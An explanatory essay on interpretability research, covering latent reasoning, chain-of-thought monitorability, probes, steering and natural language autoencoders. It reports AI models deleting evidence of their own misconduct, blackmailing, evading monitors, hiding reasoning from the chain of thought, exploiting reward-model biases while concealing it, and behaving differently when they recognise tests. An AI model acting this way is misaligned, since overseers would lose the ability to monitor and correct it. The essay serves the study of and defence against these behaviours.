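Most recent interpretability work on latent reasoning concerns two designs, Coconut and CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes. In Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. CODI also uses vectors, but learns by matching its activations at certain points to those of a model that reasons in text.

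Both designs remove one obstacle to studying a chain of thought, the random sampling of tokens. The model doesn't sample during its latent steps, so gradients can pass through the whole chain. But the long sequence of computation remains, and researchers can no longer read it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both designs on GPT-2 Small and on a Llama model with a billion parameters, giving each six latent steps. They first tested whether the models needed these steps by removing them entirely. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers, while models that reasoned in text still needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. Earlier work had claimed that Coconut solves such problems by searching many paths at once in its latent steps. These results show that the model can solve them without that search,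 though they don't rule out that it does some kind of search.

The latent steps did matter for arithmetic. To read them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to each latent vector. In one problem, the model had to calculate the total time someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The lists contained 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. When a model answered correctly, they could find a complete known solution in its latent steps 65% to 93% of the time.

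This search is fairly generous, because it looks at ten tokens per step and accepts any of several valid solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tried a method that doesn't require a known solution. They proposed a meaning for a latent step, changed the prompt, and checked whether the decoded tokens changed as expected. They could verify a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only for a minority of incorrect ones. The incorrect answers matter more for safety, since an investigator would mostly want to understand a model that had done something wrong.

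Other researchers have found a mixture of real intermediate steps and shortcuts. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises evidence that CODI computes intermediate results on some multi-step tasks but skips steps when the chain gets longer. It adds that earlier work did not explain how or why these patterns arise. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) includes a control model trained in the same format as Coconut but without feeding its latent vectors back in. If a pattern that looks like search also appears in this model, feeding the vectors back can't be the cause.

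The models in this work have at most about four billion parameters, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models used six latent steps on school-level arithmetic. A model that plans a deception over thousands of latent steps might be nothing like them, so the work may not help us understand such a model, even though it is easy to list several theories of change for it.

### Has a frontier developer adopted latent reasoning?

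Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces the next token. Nobody can read the intermediate outputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues said the company had limited this looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

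The amount of looping matters. Suppose a 50-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times instead of once. Each token then passes through 110 layers, which allows about 220 sequential steps of hidden computation instead of 100. That is still tiny compared with the 100,000 steps that 1,000 tokens allow, so the model would still have to write down most of a long argument, though with enough looping it might not.

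So Astra has not replaced its chain of thought with vectors. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Those companies have a reason to do so, because studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Astra also supports Google DeepMind's doubts about today's examples, such as Coconut and CODI. Those two feed a vector from one step of the chain to the next, while Astra repeats part of the network within a single step. A researcher who studied Coconut in detail to prepare for frontier models would have learned a different design from the one OpenAI chose.

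### Waiting or starting early

The Google DeepMind team usually advises waiting when proxy tasks are poor, but it thinks the study of latent reasoning is so young that work on any latent reasoning model will probably be instructive. Both views can be right, because they apply to different results. A detailed account of how CODI multiplies two numbers will probably be useless for a later design, so it can wait. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that a model may not need its latent steps at all is useful now, because anyone studying a new design can run the same check first.

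Early work might also influence whether developers adopt latent reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the news about Astra by asking for an industry standard on readable reasoning with "thoughtful technical specifications". To write that standard, people would need to know how much looping a model can do before important reasoning disappears from its text. Researchers could start investigating this on small looped models. The answer might change with scale, but it would be much less useful if it came after every developer had switched to latent reasoning.

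Researchers who want to detect deception in latent reasoning have a stronger case for waiting. They would need a model that deceives people in its latent steps, and models that do school-level arithmetic in six steps are a poor substitute. For now, the best projects are probably short ones that produce a check or a measurement rather than a detailed description of a particular model.

### If readable reasoning declines

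Chains of thought can become less useful even while models still write them in English. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni, Pachocki and colleagues, argued that the chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. It is valuable partly because a model that needs more reasoning steps than one forward pass allows has to write some of them down. Google DeepMind thinks it is fragile because a change in training could accidentally put pressure on what the model writes.

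OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and present at most output lengths. The model sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to, though OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

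OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, however, some of the improvement could come from the model revealing less there. OpenAI says its findings show that auditing methods need to go beyond the chain of thought.

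According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. A researcher should therefore consider architectural changes separately from other changes that could make monitoring harder, since a project may remain useful after one but not the other.

| Project | If the text reveals less | If vectors replace the text |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chains of thought | Loses value | Loses nearly all its value |
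| Ranking sentences by resampling | Still measures what the text does, but misses unwritten reasoning | Has no sentences to resample |
| Detecting influences the model doesn't mention | Gains value | Needs a new method |
| Sorting reasoning steps and steering them | Keeps most of its value | Loses the sentences that define the steps |
| Probes | Keep their value | Need retraining, and may fail |
| Decoding latent steps | Changes little | Gains the most |

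Resampling works better than monitoring when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, because it doesn't depend on the text being accurate. In the experiment with hints, it revealed an influence that the model hadn't mentioned. If vectors replaced the text, researchers could still change an intermediate state and compare the final answers, but they would need a new way to generate alternative states. In a design like Coconut, rerunning the same latent steps would produce the same vectors, so researchers might have to take vectors from another prompt. Those vectors could be as atypical for the model as handwritten sentences are now.

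If models stopped reasoning in text, most current methods would lose much of their value at once, but this is a stronger reason to hedge than to leave the area. Someone who ranks sentences by resampling could also train a probe to recognise the important steps from the model's activations, then test it on a latent reasoning model. Work that is useful within months needs less hedging. For example, the evidence about blackmail can already help people decide how to react to today's models, even if later models reason in a completely different way.

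## How earlier lines of research held up as models changed

Interpretability research on reasoning models is too new to show whether exploratory work stays useful for long. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors have a longer record. Researchers developed them on small models, and companies now use them on far more capable ones. Together with newer tools that describe activations in words, they provide a rough test of the premise that exploration yields usable results.

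### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Anthropic researchers were applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a one-layer transformer, which was already too complicated for anyone to explain fully. Many people hoped that SAE features were the true concepts a model uses, so that researchers could read any activation as a list of those concepts. Over the next year, researchers scaled SAEs to frontier models and developed new designs that reconstructed activations more accurately. But Google DeepMind learned little from the greater accuracy, because nobody could work out what a somewhat smaller error would allow an SAE to do.

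Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, therefore chose a task outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected SAEs to do well when the prompts changed, because they thought a probe limited to a few interpretable features would be more likely to learn the relevant concepts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

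The researchers trained probes to detect harmful prompts, using about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that the probes had never seen. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

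Another of their results shows why reconstruction error had been so uninformative. On the training prompts, a linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction scored less than 0.001 below one that read the original activations, but on the new prompts it scored 0.048 below. The SAE had discarded information that mattered only on the new prompts.

Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help in conditions that make probing difficult. SAEs occasionally beat ordinary methods on a dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), although unlearning in diffusion models looked more promising.

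SAEs were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed this and other accidental differences, and the corrected data probably also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems with simpler methods, so SAEs were convenient here but not essential.

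### Finding a hidden goal

One of the best-known successes with SAEs was the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers had to find the hidden goal of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its creators first trained the model on invented research documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes or avoid advising people to see a doctor. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in its reward.

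In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain how much this success depended on the SAE's training data. AI agents had previously won the game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but lost with one trained without the invented documents. A new SAE that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on general text did not reliably help their agents. The agents found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biases in reward models.

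Access to the training data didn't guarantee success either. Agents that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they assumed the misalignment came from later training and mostly looked there.

A company that audits its own model has the model's training data, so an SAE could still help. But a goal that arose by accident might not appear in any document, and then an SAE would have no text about the goal to learn from. Google DeepMind now gives SAE research less priority and treats SAEs as a tool for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic has used them this way to see which features became more active on alignment tests as Sonnet 4.5's training progressed.

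### From research probes to monitors

Probes began as an academic method for finding what information each layer of a network contains, but the harmful-intent experiment made them look much more practical. Smith and colleagues had included the linear probe mainly for comparison. It performed better than they expected, so they recommended probes for monitoring frontier models using little compute.

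*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They cost far less than having another language model read every prompt. But probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results at more than ten times the training cost. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns also remained difficult.

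The earlier score of 0.999 did not measure performance on long prompts, which mattered in production. Smith and colleagues had avoided jailbreaks with too many tokens because they slowed the experiments down. The test was otherwise serious, since its new prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks.

A high score also doesn't make a probe reliable enough to use alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million prompts are attacks, and that a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alert in twelve will be real. A developer might therefore have a larger language model review the flagged prompts, so that it reads about 1,090 prompts instead of a million. OpenAI's monitoring system has a similar structure, with probes in its first layer.

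### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues steered models of about three billion parameters to make them more or less sycophantic. A year later, Anthropic used steering to repair an alignment test on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes fourteen directions that the researchers suspected of representing evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one.

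The researchers subtracted these directions from the activations at every token. Their main test used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to act unethically. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned without steering | Highest misaligned rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
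|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The well-known figure of 8% is the highest of fourteen results on one of three tests. In the main test, every steering direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most either raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest observable effects without making the model incoherent. The 8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, though it is better evidence that the original 0% was too reassuring.

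Steering might also have caused the misbehaviour by itself. To check this, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Evaluation awareness fell less, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that steering at that strength in an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect. The control is less exact for the directions derived from pairs of prompts, because their strengths varied. Google DeepMind reports that the best method used one of those directions.

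A random control also can't rule out Google DeepMind's worry that a chosen direction contains some concept related to misalignment. Anthropic couldn't exclude this but thought it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to be about it either. In one scenario the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for natural misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

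Some evidence doesn't depend on steering. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of the suspected features predicted, slightly better than chance, whether a response was misaligned. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's normal behaviour.

Model organisms could provide a stricter check than was possible for Sonnet 4.5. Tim Hua has worked on a similar project using models that he and others trained to act differently in evaluations. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it isn't being evaluated, so they can see whether steering restores that behaviour or creates some other kind of misbehaviour.

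Steering did not solve the problem of later models recognising tests. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests on blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often recognised them as tests and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through nine alignment tests at several steering strengths. Six produced almost no sign of evaluation awareness even without steering. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the steering became stronger. In a later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Steering began as an experiment and auditors now use it repeatedly,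 but its results still need careful interpretation.

### Putting activations into words

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model is aware that it is being evaluated. But a question may suggest an answer that the activations don't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a fairly simple method and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. These oracles also confidently made things up.

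Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the leading question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the average squared error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

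the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the formula requires a description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser to write summaries of text, and penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

NLA descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, from early in the prompt, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and found such examples in the data.

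NLAs also let agents find the root cause in the hidden-goal game without access to the model's training data, which SAEs could not do. For example, agents would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of "known reward model biases" in its activations. However, the researchers had trained this NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. NLAs from a later layer revealed individual biases but not the concept of reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

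Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description indicated a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both about designing evaluations. But on a blackmail test it found less awareness than the model stated in its responses, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the method to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

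By 2026, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) were common in audits before release. For example, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to think about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*).

### Are the descriptions faithful?

An NLA description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water.

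Experiments support this worry. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true accounts of activations with two kinds of false account. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one, two or four false claims, when chance would give 50%. An auditor checking whether a model intended to deceive someone faces the harder kind of comparison, since a false account may differ from the true one in a single claim.

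Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. They use these patterns to decide which claims to trust. But they could only check claims about the text, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about a model's beliefs or intentions.

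The most demanding test was whether the tools help anyone predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent find odd behaviour in ordinary use and look for its cause by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short piece of code would do. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict, from a transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour.

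Opus predicted no better when it could also use activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. Two other companies' models gave the same result, and Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to find better ways of using the tools without success. The tools' output sometimes improved a prediction and sometimes was misleading. It usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

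This result makes the success on the hidden-goal model look less general. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a goal installed by narrow training tends to appear in the activations as something strange that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behavior is often in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

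The study allowed the tools only to read activations, so it isn't evidence against steering. It also used questions that anyone can answer by running the edited prompt, and a full investigation of this kind costs only $1 to $2. NLAs would be most valuable where no edit can give a clear answer, as with unspoken evaluation awareness. But the failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution in those cases too.

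The old problem with reconstruction error recurred when Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scores on several tasks all rose early in training. Later, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction but worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information useful to an auditor contributes little to reconstruction, so further training replaces it with something else.

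They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only briefly at the end substantially improved their accuracy. Giving the NLA activations from 28 layers at once worked about as well as using a single layer, or better. This could make it less important to guess the right layer, which the auditors of the hidden-goal model had needed to do.

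### What lasted, and whether anyone could have known

Probes and steering vectors lasted partly because they are easy to make and rely on few details of a model's architecture. A researcher can make either from two sets of examples, and can make a new one for each new model in much less time than it takes to train an SAE. They also met needs for which the obvious alternative was expensive or had failed. Developers needed to screen far more prompts than they could afford to have a language model read, and Anthropic needed an alignment test that still worked after the model had learned to recognise tests.

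SAEs have remained useful, but in a smaller role than people had hoped. Linear probes are better than SAEs for detecting harmful intent because researchers can collect examples of it. SAEs are useful when researchers don't know what to collect examples of. NLAs are now an alternative in those cases, and they did better than SAEs on the hidden-goal model.

These results would have been hard to predict by argument. Smith and colleagues had a sensible reason to expect SAE probes to perform better on new prompts, but they were wrong. Even after the experiment, they weren't sure whether a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also reports a change of mind, describing their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

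However, researchers could have found this out sooner, because linear probes were already a standard method and comparing them with SAEs needed only an open model and a few thousand prompts. Google DeepMind thinks it would have made much faster progress in 2024 if it had judged SAEs by such tasks from the start.

Nobody could have run the equivalent experiment for evaluation awareness much before 2025, because earlier models showed so little of it. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. This is the clearest case here of curiosity leading to a result that a developer used. But the team had early access to a new frontier model, so an outsider with the same idea could not have tried it.

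Four lines of work are too few to estimate a success rate, and these four are ones people still discuss. Researchers may never have published a year of work that led nowhere. Assessments also change over time. The hidden-goal game looked like a clear success for SAEs in 2025, but a year later it was evidence of their limits. An assessment of NLAs today might be just as premature.

Most of the successes also come from people with a stake in the methods. Anthropic reported the benefits of steering and NLAs on its own closed models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. The negative results are easier to trust because many come from people who had reason to hope the methods would work. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all helped to create NLAs.

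## Keeping a concrete account of how the work helps

In the first half of 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers could have named several benefits of better SAEs, but they could not have said what a smaller reconstruction error would allow anyone to do. A list of possible benefits is a reason to enter an area, but it gives little guidance on what to do next, because nearly any experiment will fit one of them.

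Having a single concrete account of how the work will help makes it easier to choose what to study. Suppose a researcher is studying why reasoning models write "Wait" and change course. They could look for the attention heads involved, repeat the observation on ten more models, or measure how often a change of course leads to a harmful plan. If they expect developers to use the results to decide which transcripts to investigate, they should first measure how often harmful plans follow. Writing the account down also shows what it assumes, for example that developers keep the transcripts and that important changes of plan appear in the text. If changes of course turn out to have nothing to do with harmful plans, the researcher has a reason to stop, which they wouldn't have if their only aim were to understand reasoning.

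The work may end up helping in a different way than the account describes, but the account is still useful if it is plausible enough to guide decisions in the meantime.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

A North Star is usually a goal for future models, so researchers can't measure progress towards it directly. A proxy task is something they can succeed or fail at today. Nanda wants both because a proxy task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, and a North Star helps them avoid insights that are true but useless.

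One theory of change can lead to quite different proxy tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of catching an AI that schemes against people. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful systems, researchers could practise on a model organism with a known goal. If it is to detect deception, they could try to catch today's models in lies that nobody trained them to tell, such as denying that they faked a test result. They would first have to find such lies and show that the model was probably deceiving someone rather than mistaken. The team thinks it is reasonable to delay work on lie detection until better examples exist.

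The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change the researcher's mind about progress towards the North Star. A task that bad methods often pass is therefore a poor proxy, however closely it resembles the real problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thinks a method has a 30% chance of working on future models, and that a method that will work has a 90% chance of succeeding on the proxy task. If a method that won't work still has a 60% chance of succeeding, success raises the researcher's estimate only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. If that chance is only 20%, success raises the estimate to 66%.

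### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind illustrates this with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. If every lie in the benchmark contains such an admission, the detector will score very well but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The researcher may not notice, because every change that makes the detector better at spotting admissions also improves the score.

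The team recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed on the proxy task without achieving the real goal, and testing it on different data. For example, a researcher could delete the admissions from the transcripts and rerun the lie detector. If the score drops sharply, the researcher needs a different proxy task, even if the detector was about to beat every published result.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that researchers should not optimise for some results. Jack Lindsey's team found that steering the model towards thinking it was in real use made it blackmail more. If they had chosen the steering vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that caused blackmail directly. Google DeepMind argues that researchers should optimise only for suppressing evaluation awareness, and measure the rate of misalignment without optimising for it. This still left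 Lindsey's team to choose among vectors, because several stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail.

### Predictions about behaviour

A proxy task can be as simple as testing a prediction that might turn out to be false. For example, a researcher who has an explanation of why a model deceives someone could predict that a small change to the prompt will stop the deception.

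Google DeepMind adds that researchers should not state the prediction purely in interpretability concepts. In studying evaluation awareness, for example, the team prefers evidence that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail over evidence that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems, from the examples that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness.

A good reason for this preference is that interpretability concepts can all be wrong at once. If people tend to misread SAE features, the researcher may have misread both the feature and the examples that seem to confirm it. Whether a model blackmails someone, by contrast, doesn't depend on any theory about features. A behavioural prediction is still weak evidence if other explanations lead to the same prediction, so Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 with random features.

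### The procedure for an exploratory project

For work that starts from curiosity, Google DeepMind recommends roughly these steps:

1. Choose a robustly useful setting.
2. Set a time-box. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise.
3. Follow curiosity freely, but stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work has become a rabbit hole.
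4. At the end, look for an objective task that tests the insight. Researchers may choose this task after seeing what they have found.
5. If there is no such task, drop the project or try another approach. An extension needs its own time limit, and the team advises against a second one.

The right time limit for a project depends on how slow the experiments are and how many people are working on them. The team calls two weeks "aggressive", and some critics think such limits prevent breakthroughs. The team cares most that researchers set a date in advance and review the project on that date, ideally with someone who isn't working on it and so has less reason to believe that the next experiment will explain everything. After several rounds that produce nothing they can validate, researchers should consider a focused project.

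At every stage the team tries simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. Another is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Simple methods give answers sooner, while more complex ones add settings to tune and more room for bugs. Whether a method counts as simple depends on what the researcher already has. The team supports inventing new methods once the standard ones have failed on a worthwhile task and someone has worked out why.

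The project behind *Base Models Know How to Reason* began when Venhoff and Arcuschin compared how a base model and a reasoning model predicted each token of the reasoning model's text. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at changing course. This suggested that the base model had the ability but didn't use it at the right times. They then built a hybrid model to test this idea.

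### Three project histories

The team calls its accounts of past projects "stylised", so they are probably tidier than the work was. They still show that a story about how the work helps can be useful at different points in a project.

From the start, Casademunt and Juang had a concrete goal of stopping a model from learning a misleading cue. One of their failed ideas was to remove the unwanted concepts from the gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. The method that worked, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes them from the activations instead and can prevent emergent misalignment. Because the task stayed the same, the researchers could compare each idea with the last. They did change datasets along the way, which carries some risk because a researcher who tries enough datasets may find one on which a bad method works.

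Obeso and Ferrando found their task afterwards. As Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, explain, they asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They gave each SAE feature j the score

s(j) = f(j, known) − f(j, unknown),

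where f is the fraction of entities that activate the feature. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so one that worked only for films would not qualify. Reversing the subtraction gave them a feature for unknown entities. The first feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the other to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

They tested these features by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, so it was much easier to make the model decline than to make it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

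A task that researchers choose after seeing their results is usually weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Google DeepMind points out that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with a model saying "I don't know". This result is more convincing because the search for features never used refusals, and the SAEs came from the base model, before the fine-tuning that encourages a chat model to decline. The work contributed less to preventing hallucinations. In another Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found an uncertainty-related feature that ranked a wrong answer above a correct one about 73% of the time, which is far from reliable.

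Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of the model's training transcripts, which it calls a proof of concept. Researchers read some outputs themselves and used two automated raters, one to look for anomalies and one to look for evaluation awareness. The raters match the team's two tentative North Stars. Finding evaluation awareness in the transcripts doesn't show that training caused it, so the natural next step is to ask whether training rewarded it, and why, whereas a researcher without a North Star might have just collected more odd quotations.

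One oddity in the transcripts was text that resembled frustration. A later study by other researchers shows how to turn this kind of observation into an objective task. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10. Over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's eight-turn conversations were rated at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

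Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring prompts, which lowered Gemma's average rating in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. They then trained the model to prefer the calm answer in each of 280 pairs. This reduced the share of responses scoring 5 or more across their tests from 35% to 0.3% without harming the model's maths or reasoning. The model might have learned only to hide its distress, an example of Goodhart's law, so they also looked for negative emotions in its activations and found that the training had suppressed those too. They still warn that this kind of fix may not be enough for more capable models if the underlying causes remain.

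### Lindsey's looser approach

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey is wary of focusing too much on objective tasks, which he finds useful for validation at the end but not very helpful during the research.

The study of the Assistant, the character a chatbot normally plays, is a good example. Christina Lu led it, with Lindsey as a mentor. It began with the vague question of what the Assistant is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. The published version, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. It then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three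 models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the normal Assistant lay close to the reviewer end.

They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles. To keep a model in character, they changed its activations h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how Assistant-like the activation is, and τ is the lowest value they allow. If the measure is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds 3v and brings it up to 5. If the measure is already above 5, nothing changes. On jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The figure is somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and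 reported the best.

The DeepMind team's rules would have given the project two weeks and one extension, so it might have been abandoned. The team itself suspects that the project would have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. It says Lindsey's group can safely be less strict because the group has early access to new frontier models and private data, and unusually good taste in which threads to follow. Access can't fully explain this study, since anyone could have used the same three models. Researchers have more trouble judging their own taste, so those without a record of successful explorations should probably keep the time limit.

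### A checklist for actionable interpretability

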